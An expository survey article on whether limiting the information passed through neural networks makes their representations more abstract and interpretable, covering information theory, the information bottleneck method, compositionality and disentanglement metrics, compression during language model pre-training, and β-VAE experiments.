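# Do Communication Bottlenecks Make Learned Representations More Abstract and Legible?

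## What counts as a bottleneck, as abstract and as legible

A communication bottleneck is a limit on the information that can pass from one part of a system to another. In machine learning, the system is usually a neural network or several networks working together. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which training adjusts. For each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations, which make up its representation of that input. Nobody assigns these numbers a meaning in advance, and people usually find them hard to interpret.

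Researchers in several fields have suspected that a network with a tighter channel would keep general properties and drop detail, so its representations would become more abstract and therefore easier for people to read. But a representation can have either property without the other. For example, a system can sort its inputs into sensible groups and mark them with signs that no outsider understands, while a plain-English inventory of every scratch on a table is readable but not abstract.

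### Bits, entropy and capacity

The vocabulary comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding work of information theory. A source picks a message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, the signal crosses a channel, and a receiver rebuilds the message. In machine learning, the encoder produces the message or representation, and the decoder must work from it alone.

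Suppose the encoder sees one of eight equally likely objects, one for each combination of red or blue, round or square, and large or small. Identifying the object takes three yes-or-no answers, or 3 bits (log₂ 8 = 3). If each message is a single symbol chosen from four, it can carry at most 2 bits (log₂ 4 = 2), which is the channel's capacity. Some objects therefore have to share a symbol, and a decoder that receives a shared symbol has to guess which object the encoder saw.

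Entropy extends the count to outcomes that are not equally likely. For a variable X it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), the average uncertainty about X in bits. It is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches log₂ n when n outcomes are equally likely. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) compares the full text of *King Lear* with a document of the same length that repeats only the words "king" and "lear". Converted to bits, the entropy of the word frequencies is about 10.4 for the play and exactly 1 for the two-word document.

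Mutual information, written I(X;T), is the number of bits that the message T provides about the object X: I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T), where H(X|T) is the uncertainty that remains after the message arrives. If each of the four symbols covers two objects, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the message provides 2 bits. A code that gives three objects their own symbols and makes the other five share the fourth provides only about 1.55 bits. Yet the best possible decoder picks the right object half the time under either code, so codes that provide different amounts of information can lead to equal success at a task.

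The number of bits also doesn't show which objects share a symbol. There are 105 ways to split eight objects into four pairs, and all of them provide 2 bits. Only three preserve two properties and drop the third, for instance by keeping colour and shape and ignoring size. Shannon deliberately set this question aside, writing that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". Determining whether a code is abstract or legible therefore requires further measures.

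### Kinds of limit

Researchers have restricted the channel in seven main ways.

| Limit | What it restricts | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|
| Information penalty | Bits about the input that a representation keeps, at a price set in training | The rest of the same network |
| Restricted internal messages | What one module can send to the others at each step | Other modules of the same network |
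| Short discrete messages | The number of symbols and the length of the message | Another agent |
| Fewer dimensions | How many numbers a layer holds | The next layer |
| Few active features | How many entries of a large dictionary can be active at once | A decoder that rebuilds the activations, and researchers who inspect the entries |
| Named concepts | The content, which must be scores for concepts that people chose, or an English description | A later predictor, and people |
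| Written text | The form in which intermediate work passes to later steps | The same model as it continues, and people who monitor it |

Not all of these bottlenecks cap the number of bits. The information penalty does so most directly, because the information bottleneck objective penalizes I(X;T) itself. Using fewer dimensions need not reduce information, since one real number of unlimited precision could index any number of objects. The number of dimensions limits information only when there is noise or rounding. Sparse codes can also carry more information than they appear to. Choosing four active features out of 1,000 allows about 41 billion combinations, or 35 bits, before counting how strongly each feature is active. Twenty words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 could carry about 312 bits. Sparse features, named concepts and text restrict the form of what passes through more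 than the amount.

The last column of the table matters for legibility because, when only another piece of machinery reads the message, training rewards any code that the machinery can use and gives no advantage to one that people can follow.

### Measuring abstraction

A representation is abstract if it keeps what many cases share, drops detail, and works on new cases. No single number measures all of this, so researchers have measured at least four different things.

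The simplest sense of abstraction is grouping, the extent to which cases that belong together get the same representation. Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, treat a network's mapping from sentences to activations as if it were a language. They divide the range of each activation into equal-width bins, which turns a list of numbers into a string of symbols, and then compute entropies. The entropy given a word is zero if the word has the same representation in every sentence, and rises as the representation varies more with context. Variation is the average of this entropy over all words, and regularity is how much knowing the word reduces entropy. Both measures depend on labels that the researcher supplies, such as words or parts of speech, so a network that groups its inputs sensibly by a property nobody labelled would score poorly.

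Compositional structure is a stronger requirement. A compositional code builds messages from reusable parts, so that the meaning of the whole follows from the parts and their arrangement. Its opposite, a holistic code, pairs each object with an unrelated message, as a lookup table does. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) knew of no formal mathematical definition of compositionality and used topographic similarity, a measure from research on language evolution. For every pair of objects, the measure compares the distance between the objects, such as the number of properties in which they differ, with the number of single-symbol edits needed to turn one object's message into the other's. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between these two distances across all pairs. It is high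 when similar objects get similar messages and near zero for a random lookup table.

Even a perfectly compositional code can get a low score. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) gives an example in which the objects are strings of four letters and each letter has its own block of three symbols. Changing the last letter from x to q turns the block mmm into mmg, which is one edit. Changing it from x to b gives ggg, which is three edits, although the object has again changed by one letter. Because of this unevenness, the code scores only 0.497. The paper therefore reports each code's score as a fraction of what a perfect code gets on the same objects, and does not compare scores between games.

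Conklin's deeper objection is that the usual measures of compositionality really measure regularity. Synonyms such as "dog", "canine", "pup" and "mutt" lower the score because they put distance between messages that mean nearly the same thing, yet English is still compositional. Other evidence also suggests that topographic similarity misses something. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) extracts the smallest meaningful units from languages that artificial agents invented and counts how many elementary meanings each unit bundles together. The count should be close to one in a cleanly compositional language, but it shows no obvious correlation with topographic similarity.

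For representations made of numbers, the corresponding idea is separation of factors, usually called disentanglement. The factors are the independent properties that generate the data, such as the colour, shape and size of the eight objects. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, find no unanimously accepted definition and distinguish three properties. A representation is modular if each dimension responds to at most one factor, compact if each factor occupies one or a few dimensions, and explicit if the value of a factor can be recovered from it. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018) adds to explicitness that, for categories, a linear rule (a weighted sum and a threshold) must be enough to recover the value.

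Under the linear requirement, a message can determine a property without making it explicit. Suppose the first mark of a two-mark message about the eight objects gives the colour and the second gives the shape. Both properties are then explicit. Now suppose the second mark instead takes one value for red round and blue square objects and the other value for the rest. The message still provides 2 bits and determines the shape, but only when both marks are used together, and no linear rule recovers the shape from them.

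Compactness is the contested property. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that two dimensions can represent an angle better than one, because a single number jumps where the circle closes, while the sine and cosine together vary continuously. Real factors also tend to be correlated, as a fruit's type is with its colour, and then no representation separates them cleanly. The metrics also disagree with each other. In an earlier comparison that Carbonneau and colleagues describe, five of six metrics agreed on a set of simple synthetic images but only mildly on more realistic ones.

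A test of transfer comes closest to the everyday meaning of abstraction. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to read a variable from neural activity under some conditions and test it under new ones. They call its accuracy under the new conditions cross-condition generalisation performance, and count a variable as abstract when that accuracy is significantly higher than randomly placed activity patterns would give. In their main experiment, monkeys switched between two unannounced contexts, each with its own rules for responding to four images. A classifier might be trained to tell the contexts apart on rewarded trials only, then tested on unrewarded ones. If the activity patterns for the different trial types are scattered at random, the classifier succeeds on held-out trials of familiar types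 but fails the transfer test. It passes the transfer test if the patterns cluster by context, or if context and reward vary along separate directions, like two adjacent sides of a square.

In the recordings, shortly after an image appeared, a classifier could read the context from the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9, yet transfer was at chance. *Bernardi and colleagues* found the same gap between decoding and transfer in an artificial network trained on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether a digit was odd or even and whether it was large or small. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four, and a classifier could read nearly all of them almost perfectly from the last hidden layer. Only the two divisions that the network had to report transferred significantly better than chance. That layer had 100 units for eight digits,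 so the demands of a task can produce abstraction without a narrow channel. An experiment that attributes abstraction to a bottleneck therefore has to rule out the task as the cause.

*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* later followed such a representation as it formed. A classifier trained to tell two contexts apart using one pair of colours was tested on a second pair, and by the end of the animals' learning it transferred reliably.

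### Testing legibility

A representation is legible if a person, or a tool tested against people, can say what it means and predict its effects. Conklin writes that "interpretability has an audience: humans", but none of the measures of abstraction involves people. *Concept-Best-Matching* (2024) notes that topographic similarity, for example, does not map the parts of a message to concepts in natural language.

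The most direct test of legibility is to show people the message, or examples of what activates a feature, and ask them to predict which new input will produce the same message or what the system will do next. Their accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of a group making the same predictions without this information.

A large model may have millions of features, which people would be slow to test, so researchers often automate the test. One language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. Another model, given only the description, predicts where the feature will be active in new text, and the score measures how accurate those predictions are. The score can substitute for a measure of human understanding only to the extent that someone has checked that the two agree. It also covers only when a feature is active, which may reveal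 little about what the network does with it.

Editing the message addresses that gap. If a message seems to mean "red, round", a researcher can replace the part that seems to mean red with one that seems to mean blue, then check whether the decoder chooses a blue round object. If nothing changes, the reading was wrong or the information is travelling by another route. If more changes than the reading predicts, the channel may be carrying information beyond what its labels or words state, which researchers call leakage. People can find a message convincing and predict ordinary cases well without noticing the leakage.

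### Why a squeeze might help, and why it might not

The intuition behind the hypothesis is that a sender short of bits cannot describe everything. If the receiver's task depends on colour and shape, a good code will use its 2 bits for those and leave out size, which is already a small abstraction. When there are many objects, reusing the same blocks across messages should also help. In the four-letter example above, each letter can take eight values, so there are 4,096 objects. A table of eight three-symbol blocks is enough to write or read a message for any of them. Abstraction would then help legibility, because a newcomer would have to learn eight entries instead of 4,096.

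Yet reusing parts saves memory and learning without shortening the message. Twelve two-valued symbols allow exactly 4,096 messages, one for each object, and a random lookup table fits that channel as well as the orderly code does, so a short message does not by itself favour reusable parts. Research on language evolution, as Anand and colleagues summarise it, instead points to the pressure for a language to be simple enough to learn from a few examples and rich enough to tell things apart.

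A limit on message length can even rule out codes that give each attribute its own block of symbols. Anand and colleagues also describe a game with three-letter objects, six possible values per letter, and messages of eight two-valued symbols. There are 216 objects and 256 messages, so every object can have its own message. But a separate block for each letter would take three symbols per letter, or nine in all, and a message has only eight. One code that does fit treats the three letters as the digits of a number in base six and writes that number in binary. The object kbq becomes 142, or 10001110. Replacing k with j gives 106, or 01101010, which changes four of the eight symbols even though two of the three letters are the same. The code is systematic and loses no information, but it is illegible to anyone who doesn't know the rule.

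Lachmann, Newman and Moore, in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, start from Shannon's result that a channel carries the most information when all messages are equally likely. A stream of such messages looks random to anyone who does not know the language, and any visible pattern is a sign of imperfect encoding. Ordinary English is far less efficient. Shannon estimated that the structure of the language determines about half of what people write, which is why readers can restore missing letters. He also mentions Basic English, which is limited to 850 words. It is highly redundant, and passages grow longer when translated into it. Limiting vocabulary but not length therefore tends to make a code more redundant, while capping total bits tends to make it less so.

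## Penalising the information a representation keeps

The most direct way to narrow a channel is to penalise every bit that passes through it. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) worked out the best representation under such a penalty. Shannon had set aside the question of which information in a signal matters, and they answered it by introducing a second variable, Y. Information about a signal X is relevant if it helps to predict Y. For example, a recording of speech has far more entropy than a transcript of the words. The pitch of the voice is mostly irrelevant if Y is the transcript, but worth keeping if Y is the identity of the speaker.

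### The objective and the trade-off curve

The method looks for a representation T, computed from X alone, that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term, which is penalised, is the number of bits that T keeps about the input. The second, which is rewarded, is the number of bits that T provides about Y, and β sets its weight relative to the first. When β is zero, the best T gives every input the same code. As β grows, the best T becomes more detailed.

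The eight objects from the earlier example differ in colour, shape and size. If Y is the colour and β = 2, a T that encodes only the colour scores 1 − 2 = −1. A T that identifies the object completely scores 3 − 2 = 1, one that encodes only the size scores 1 − 0 = 1, and an empty message scores 0. The colour message has the lowest score, so minimising the score discards shape and size. Someone has to choose Y, but they don't have to list the details to ignore.

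The trade-off curve shows the most bits about Y that any representation can provide for each number of bits it keeps about X. Researchers draw it on the information plane, a chart with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. The curve cannot rise above the diagonal, because T gets all its information about Y through X. It goes flat once T contains all the information X has about Y. For the eight objects, it climbs the diagonal to (1, 1) and then runs level to (3, 1). The size-only message sits at (1, 0), one bit below the curve.

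When there are finitely many inputs and codes, the best assignment has the form

p(t|x) = p(t) / Z(x,β) × exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]).

Here p(t|x) is the probability that input x gets code t, p(t) is the overall probability of that code, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much predictions about Y made from the code differ from those made from the input, and is zero when they agree. Inputs that predict similar things about Y therefore tend to share a code, and inputs with identical predictions have the same probability of getting each code, however different they look. This gives a precise mathematical form to the idea of abstraction as grouping, and researchers have used the same trade-off to explain how human languages divide up colours.

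### A version that networks can be trained on

Finding the best T requires calculating the two mutual informations. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) point out in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* that calculating them exactly is practical only when the variables are all discrete or all jointly Gaussian, which rules out photographs passing through a neural network. They replace each term with a bound that a network can estimate from samples.

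For each input, the encoder outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, and the code is a random draw from that distribution. This noise limits the information in the code. A decoder q(y|t) predicts the label from the code. The quality of its predictions gives a lower bound on I(T;Y), since no decoder can use information that the code lacks.

For the other term, the researchers fix a reference distribution r(t), in their experiments a Gaussian centred on zero and equally wide in every direction. The average divergence of the clouds from this reference is an upper bound on I(X;T). If every cloud coincides with the reference, the code reveals nothing about the input and the penalty is zero. A tight cloud far from the centre is expensive. Training minimises the average of

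−log q(y|t) + β D[p(t|x) ‖ r(t)].

Writing each draw as the mean plus the spread times random noise lets ordinary gradient training adjust the mean and the spread. Alemi and colleagues multiply the penalty by β, so a larger β means more compression, unlike in the original version.

They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. With a code of 256 numbers and β at 0.001, the network misclassified 1.13% of test images, against 1.38% for the same kind of network without the penalty. Errors rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where the code held fewer than the 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) needed to identify one of ten digits. The best results came when the upper bound on I(X;T) was between 10 and 100 bits, so even a network penalised for keeping information did best with room for well over the 3.3-bit minimum.

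In a version with only two numbers per code, the researchers could plot the clouds. As β rose, the clouds for different images of the same digit spread and overlapped. At intermediate values of β, the network still classified well, but it would have been hard to tell which image of a digit a code stood for. The penalty had made the codes more abstract by removing details of the individual image and keeping its class, although the classes themselves came from the labels.

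### Why the score is blind to meaning

A harder test of the objective is to give T fewer bits than the labels need, so that some classes have to share a code. Suppose each picture is equally likely to show a Labrador, a poodle, a martini glass or a champagne flute. Naming the class takes 2 bits, but T has only one. A person would probably use that bit to separate dogs from glasses.

That grouping gives I(X;T) = 1, because the picture determines which of two equally likely codes appears. It also gives I(T;Y) = 1, because the code reduces the uncertainty about the label from 2 bits to 1. Grouping Labradors with martini glasses and poodles with champagne flutes gives the same two values, because the picture still determines one of two equally likely codes and each code still leaves two equally likely labels. Every version of the objective therefore gives the two groupings the same score, whatever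 the value of β.

*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) showed that problems of this kind arise whenever each input has exactly one correct label, as in most classification tasks. Tracey told R&D World that the measure rates grouping martini glasses with Labradors as highly as grouping them with champagne flutes.

In the original method, researchers use Y to judge which inputs are similar, because they rarely know the right measure of similarity in advance. But when labels are exact, Y contains no information about similarity between classes. Pictures of a Labrador and a poodle each predict their own label with certainty, so their predictions differ as much as those for a Labrador and a martini glass.

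The result changes when labels reflect resemblance. Suppose people labelling the pictures call one in five Labradors a poodle and one in five poodles a Labrador, and confuse the two glasses equally often. The table compares five representations under exact labels and these confused ones.

| What T reports | I(X;T) | I(T;Y), exact labels | I(T;Y), confused labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or glass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
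| Labrador or martini glass, against poodle or flute | 1 | 1 | 0.28 |
| The class on heads and a blank on tails | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| The class | 2 | 2 | 1.28 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sensible grouping is far better than the odd one when labels are confused, but its advantage shrinks as labels become more exact. If people confuse one picture in a hundred, the odd grouping provides 0.92 bits and the sensible one provides 1. This fits Kolchinsky and colleagues' finding that their results hold approximately when labels are nearly exact. The advantage also depends on people confusing classes that resemble each other. If errors were spread evenly over all the other classes, every pairing would have the same score.

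The coin toss in the third row is a version of what Kolchinsky and colleagues call an "uninteresting" solution. It saves bits by dropping half of its messages at random, without grouping anything. When the labels are exact, it still reaches the same point on the trade-off curve as the dog-or-glass message.

The table also shows that adjusting β cannot produce a one-bit summary when labels are exact. The objective to be maximised, I(T;Y) − β I(X;T), is 2 − 2β for naming the class, 1 − β for any of the one-bit messages and 0 for silence. Naming the class scores highest whenever β is below 1, and silence scores highest whenever it is above 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues fix this by squaring I(X;T), which changes the objective to I(T;Y) − β I(X;T)². At β = 0.5, the three scores are then 0, 0.5 and 0, so a one-bit message scores highest, although the formula still does not determine which one.

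They confirmed both problems on the handwritten digits, using a noisy layer of two units as T. The ordinary objective produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, a tight cluster for each of the ten digits, or a single cluster for everything. The squared version produced ten, six, three or one clusters as β rose. In one solution with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own, and the other eight digits shared the third. Repeating the training at the same β gave different groupings.

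The score doesn't measure legibility either, because any one-to-one recoding of T leaves both mutual informations unchanged. Anyone who knows the recoding can recover the original message. Suppose T represents four classes with two digits, using 00 for Labrador, 01 for poodle, 10 for martini glass and 11 for champagne flute. The first digit separates dogs from glasses. If the codes for poodle and flute are swapped, the dogs become 00 and 11 and the glasses 01 and 10, so neither digit alone shows whether the picture contains a dog. The score stays the same, as it would if the code were encrypted.

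The trainable version is a little more selective, because its decoder must be able to use the code and its penalty depends on the shape of the clouds. But when the reference distribution is a round Gaussian, rotating all the codes together leaves the penalty unchanged, and a linear decoder can undo the rotation. So a single dimension doesn't have to represent anything a person would recognise. Designers who want particular meanings have to supply them separately, for example by specifying the concepts a layer must encode and penalising any other information it carries.

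### Whether ordinary training compresses

Most networks are trained without any penalty on the information they keep. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that they compress anyway. They tracked small fully connected networks, with up to seven layers, learning a simple two-way classification. *Why & When Deep Learning Works* (2017) summarises the result as a fast phase in each layer, in which errors fell, followed by a slow phase of compression. On the information plane, I(T;Y) rose first and I(X;T) fell later. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small random batches of data. They credited the compression with the networks' success on new cases. If they were right, deep networks would become more abstract without any designed bottleneck.

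Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, found that the second phase depended on the activation function, the rule that each unit applies to its summed input. Networks using tanh compressed, while those using ReLU did not but still did well on new cases. Tanh maps every value to between −1 and 1, and as the weights grow during training, more values fall near the two ends. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it has no upper limit. Saxe and colleagues also reproduced the compression when training on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause it.

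The results did support one part of the original idea. When inputs mixed relevant and irrelevant information, the hidden layers discarded the irrelevant part, sometimes even as their total information about the input kept rising. They did this while the network was fitting the data, not in a separate phase. This may be the more important result for abstraction, because a fall in total information does not show which information was lost.

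Researchers then disputed whether anyone had measured compression at all. In a network without noise, each layer is a fixed function of the input. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) summarises an argument by Goldfeld and colleagues that I(X;T) is then either constant or infinite. Early studies got finite, changing estimates because they sorted activations into bins, and this rounding limited the information. A falling estimate could therefore mean only that activations had moved into fewer bins, which shows how they cluster but not that the network lost information.

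Later results depended heavily on the estimator and the task. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, review studies that found compression with ReLU when the data contained irrelevant information, and one that found both phases in a large image network. Instead of using mutual information, they train a decoder to reconstruct each layer's input from its output. In seven of nine image networks, among layers that combine neighbouring positions, a linear decoder could recover nearly all the variance in the first layer's input but only 10% to 40% of it in the last layer's. The best predictor of how much was lost was how many numbers a layer had to compress its input into. Trained layers differed from random ones of the same shape, but the direction of the difference varied across networks. Much of this loss of information therefore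 comes from the architecture rather than from learning.

Westphal and colleagues responded to the measurement problem by changing the definition of compression. Their generalised theory uses synergy, the information that several variables provide only when read together. If an output is 1 exactly when two random binary inputs differ, neither input alone provides any information about it, but the pair determines it. For N input features, their measure is

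Syn(X→Y) = I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σᵢ [I(X₋ᵢ;Y) + I(Xᵢ;Y)],

where Xᵢ is one feature and X₋ᵢ is all the others. In the two-input example it equals 1 bit. With a complexity term based on synergy, Westphal and colleagues found a compression phase for all five activation functions they tried, whereas the standard measure showed one only for tanh. Across image networks of 20 to 110 layers, those that combined image content and random alterations of the image more synergistically also had a smaller gap between training and test performance (r = −0.79).

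These results support the idea that general solutions combine many features of the input. They do not establish that I(X;T) itself falls, and the estimates still rely on binning, which the researchers chose for speed and use only to follow trends. Synergy also does not make a network easier to read, because a person cannot find a property that depends on many inputs together by inspecting them one at a time.

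### Compression in language models

Until recently, almost all the evidence came from small networks and image classifiers. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) extended it to large language models during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A passage can continue in many ways, and text that mentions a Labrador tends to continue much like text that mentions a poodle, so Y contains information about which inputs are alike. This weakens the objection from exact labels, but the one from recoding still applies.

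In this study, X is the text up to a given point, Y is the text after it, and T is the model's activations. Sorting each activation into bins would need far too much memory for models of this size, so Conklin and colleagues scale each activation vector to length one and compare its direction with 100 random reference directions. Each vector gets weights that add up to one, with more weight on the reference directions closest to its own. Averaging the weights over many vectors gives a distribution, whose entropy is low if the vectors point in similar directions and high if they are spread out. The mutual information with a label is this entropy minus the average entropy among vectors that share a label. The researchers average over layers and rescale the results so that the maximum is 1.

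Most long passages occur only once, so the labels have to be short. The researchers use one to four tokens (words or pieces of words) on each side and 10,000 samples of web text. They call I(X;T) complexity and I(T;Y) expressivity, and measure how well compressed a model is by the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), which they treat as having a maximum of 1.

The study mainly examined three OLMo2 models, with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, whose developers released copies saved throughout training. In the 7-billion model, information about the following text rose first. Then, as improvement in prediction began to level off, information about the current token fell while expressivity held steady, and the ratio moved towards 1. This second phase lasted for most of training. When the labels were three or four tokens long, the two quantities fell together. The 32-billion model followed a similar path. The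 1-billion model completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the limit.

Size alone does not explain the difference. In the Pythia family, which trained on far less text, the 1.4-billion-parameter model went through both phases, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still in the expansion phase late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger model had not trained for long enough, and that compression depends on a model's size relative to its training data.

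They then compared 47 finished open-weight models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Models with lower token complexity tended to score higher (r = −0.38). Expressivity alone barely correlated with scores (r = 0.08), but the ratio of the two predicted them better than either measure did separately (r = 0.52). The strongest predictor was how much information the activations carried about which of two answers people had preferred (r = 0.76). This measure also predicted instruction-following, which the ratio did not. The kind of information a model keeps therefore seems to matter at least as much as the amount. The models differ in many other ways, so these correlations do not show that compression causes good performance.

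The claim that training approaches *optimal* compression needs further qualification. Conklin and colleagues could not compute the true trade-off curve for models with large vocabularies, so they used the diagonal, where I(T;Y) equals I(X;T). The true curve may lie below it. The diagonal is also a guaranteed limit only if T depends only on X, but a model's activations depend on the whole preceding passage, and X in these estimates is at most four tokens. A few of the four-token estimates crossed the diagonal, which the researchers attributed to sparse data. The rise and later fall are better supported, since they also appeared with other text and with half as many reference directions.

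It is less clear that the second phase makes representations more abstract. At the level of single tokens, I(X;T) is how much knowing the word reduces the entropy of its representation, the same kind of quantity as Conklin and Smith's regularity. It can fall because different words come to share a representation, which is abstraction by grouping, or because the same word gets more varied representations in different contexts, which makes each one more specific. Better models devoted a smaller share of their information to the current token and a larger share to the two-, three- and four-token context, so at least part of the change comes from representations varying more with context. The study did not test whether people could interpret the activations. And since pre-training did not penalise information, any abstraction came from the task, as it did in the network that Bernardi and colleagues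 trained to sort digits.

### What remains in a narrow output

If networks discarded everything irrelevant to the answer, little besides the answer would remain at the last step. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What do your logits know?* on three models that answer questions about images. They showed each model a picture and asked it to say in one word whether the picture contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. The answer is a single bit. To produce it, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the probability of each possible reply.

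The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover other facts about the picture from different numbers of top-scoring logits and from the model's internal activations. The table gives the results for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, on computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects. The first two columns of results concern the object in the question, and the last gives the average error in estimating the number of other objects.

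| What the probe could read | Colour, accuracy | Size, accuracy | Other objects, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Variants of "yes" and "no" (about 10 to 13) | 0.36 | 0.65 | 1.67 |
| About 30 to 40 logits | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| About 70 logits | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| More than 500 logits | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Best internal layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

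Probes recover almost nothing about the object's colour or size from the top two logits, which are essentially "yes" and "no". With a few dozen more logits, they recover its colour nearly as well as they do from the whole internal layer. This is partly because the question often mentions the colour. But Fedzechkina and colleagues also separated the properties that the question mentioned from those it did not, and the probes recovered both well from about half as many logits as the model has layers. Background details were harder to recover, and for some the probes did no better than chance even with hundreds of logits. The output therefore favours relevant information, but it is far from a minimal summary.

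A probe shows that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Fedzechkina and colleagues report that the extra details did not in practice change the probability of a yes or no. The experiment shows that a narrow task and a late position in the network are not enough to remove the details. It does not test whether a penalty on information would remove them, because no one had trained these models with one.

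The result is compatible with the compression Conklin and colleagues measured, because the two studies use different versions of Y. The colour of a sphere is irrelevant to whether the sphere is there, but it could matter to the next question about the same picture. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has to handle many tasks that nobody specified in advance, which leaves open what its Y should be.

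Users can also recover some of the surplus information from a model's outputs. Several commercial services show users the top 20 logits for each token. When the researchers limited their probes to those logits, accuracy on the object's colour fell to between 0.37 and 0.48 for the same model, still three to four times the baseline. In a separate test on two of the tasks, about 100 queries were enough to train a probe that did better than chance.

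## Restricting messages between the parts of one network

Penalizing the total information in a code does not determine which part of the code carries which property. Researchers have therefore tried restricting individual channels inside a network, hoping that each would come to carry a property a person could name. A channel may be a single dimension of a code or everything one module passes to another.

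### Separate dimensions for separate factors

An autoencoder compresses an input, such as a picture, into a short code and rebuilds the input from the code alone. In 2017 Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE (VAE stands for variational autoencoder), which applies the variational information penalty with the picture itself as Y. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β D[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)].

Here x is the picture, z is its code, and the cloud q(z|x) and the round reference Gaussian p(z) have the same roles as before. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and raising β limits how much information the code can carry about the picture. At β = 1 the formula is the one for an ordinary variational autoencoder.

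Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, explain why a tight channel might separate properties such as position and colour. When the channel is tight, the clouds of codes for different pictures overlap, and the decoder sometimes confuses one picture with another. This leads to the smallest errors when pictures with neighbouring codes look alike. The researchers trained two models on pictures of a blurred dot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The model with β at 1 spread the position over four dimensions, and in places a small step in the code made the dot jump. The model with β at 150 used two dimensions, and small steps moved the dot slightly.

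This explains why the codes become smooth, but a smooth code stays smooth after rotating its axes, so each dimension could still mix several properties. Burgess and colleagues argue that the noise makes dimensions line up with properties. The encoder can set the amount of noise separately for each dimension, but not along a diagonal between two dimensions. An error of a few pixels in a shape's position damages the rebuilt picture more than a small error in its rotation, so position needs more precision. To give position more precision than rotation, the encoder has to put them on different dimensions.

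They then tested which properties a model encodes first when its budget is limited, using simple white shapes that varied in position, size, shape and rotation. A simplified model received the true properties of each picture and learned how much noise to add to each one as the researchers raised its budget from 0.5 to 25 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Below 5 nats, the whole budget went to position. Size began to receive some at about 6 nats, and the rebuilt pictures showed the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8. Because this model received the properties already separated, the test shows only the order in which it encodes them as the budget grows. That order depends on how many pixels each property affects, so a detail that covers few pixels would come late even if it mattered a lot to a person.

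The same schedule worked on a real β-VAE, which had to learn the properties from the pictures. On coloured shapes, it learned separate dimensions for vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, and three more for colour. Burgess and colleagues judged this by changing one dimension at a time and looking at the resulting pictures. On pictures of chairs, each dimension seemed to change one or a few features, such as viewing angle or leg style, but the right set of factors was unclear.

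### Why unlabelled data cannot identify the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can separate the factors behind arbitrary data from unlabelled examples alone. A simple case shows why. Suppose two independent factors, a and b, generate a set of pictures, and each follows the standard bell curve. Define

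u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

Like a and b, these two mixtures are independent and follow the standard bell curve, and anyone who knows u and v can recover a and b. The same pictures, with the same frequencies, could therefore have come from a process whose real factors were u and v. A code with one dimension for a and one for b separates the factors of the first process but mixes those of the second. Nobody can tell from unlabelled pictures alone, however many there are, which process produced them. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent continuous factors. For any such set, infinitely many recodings make every new factor depend on every old one while the data look the same.

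A limit on bits therefore cannot by itself select the factors people recognise. It also needs a further assumption, which may be hidden in the model's design. The β-VAE makes one such assumption by adding noise to each dimension separately, and this can work when it suits the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that real data may have structure that the theorem does not account for and that steers some models to the right solution.

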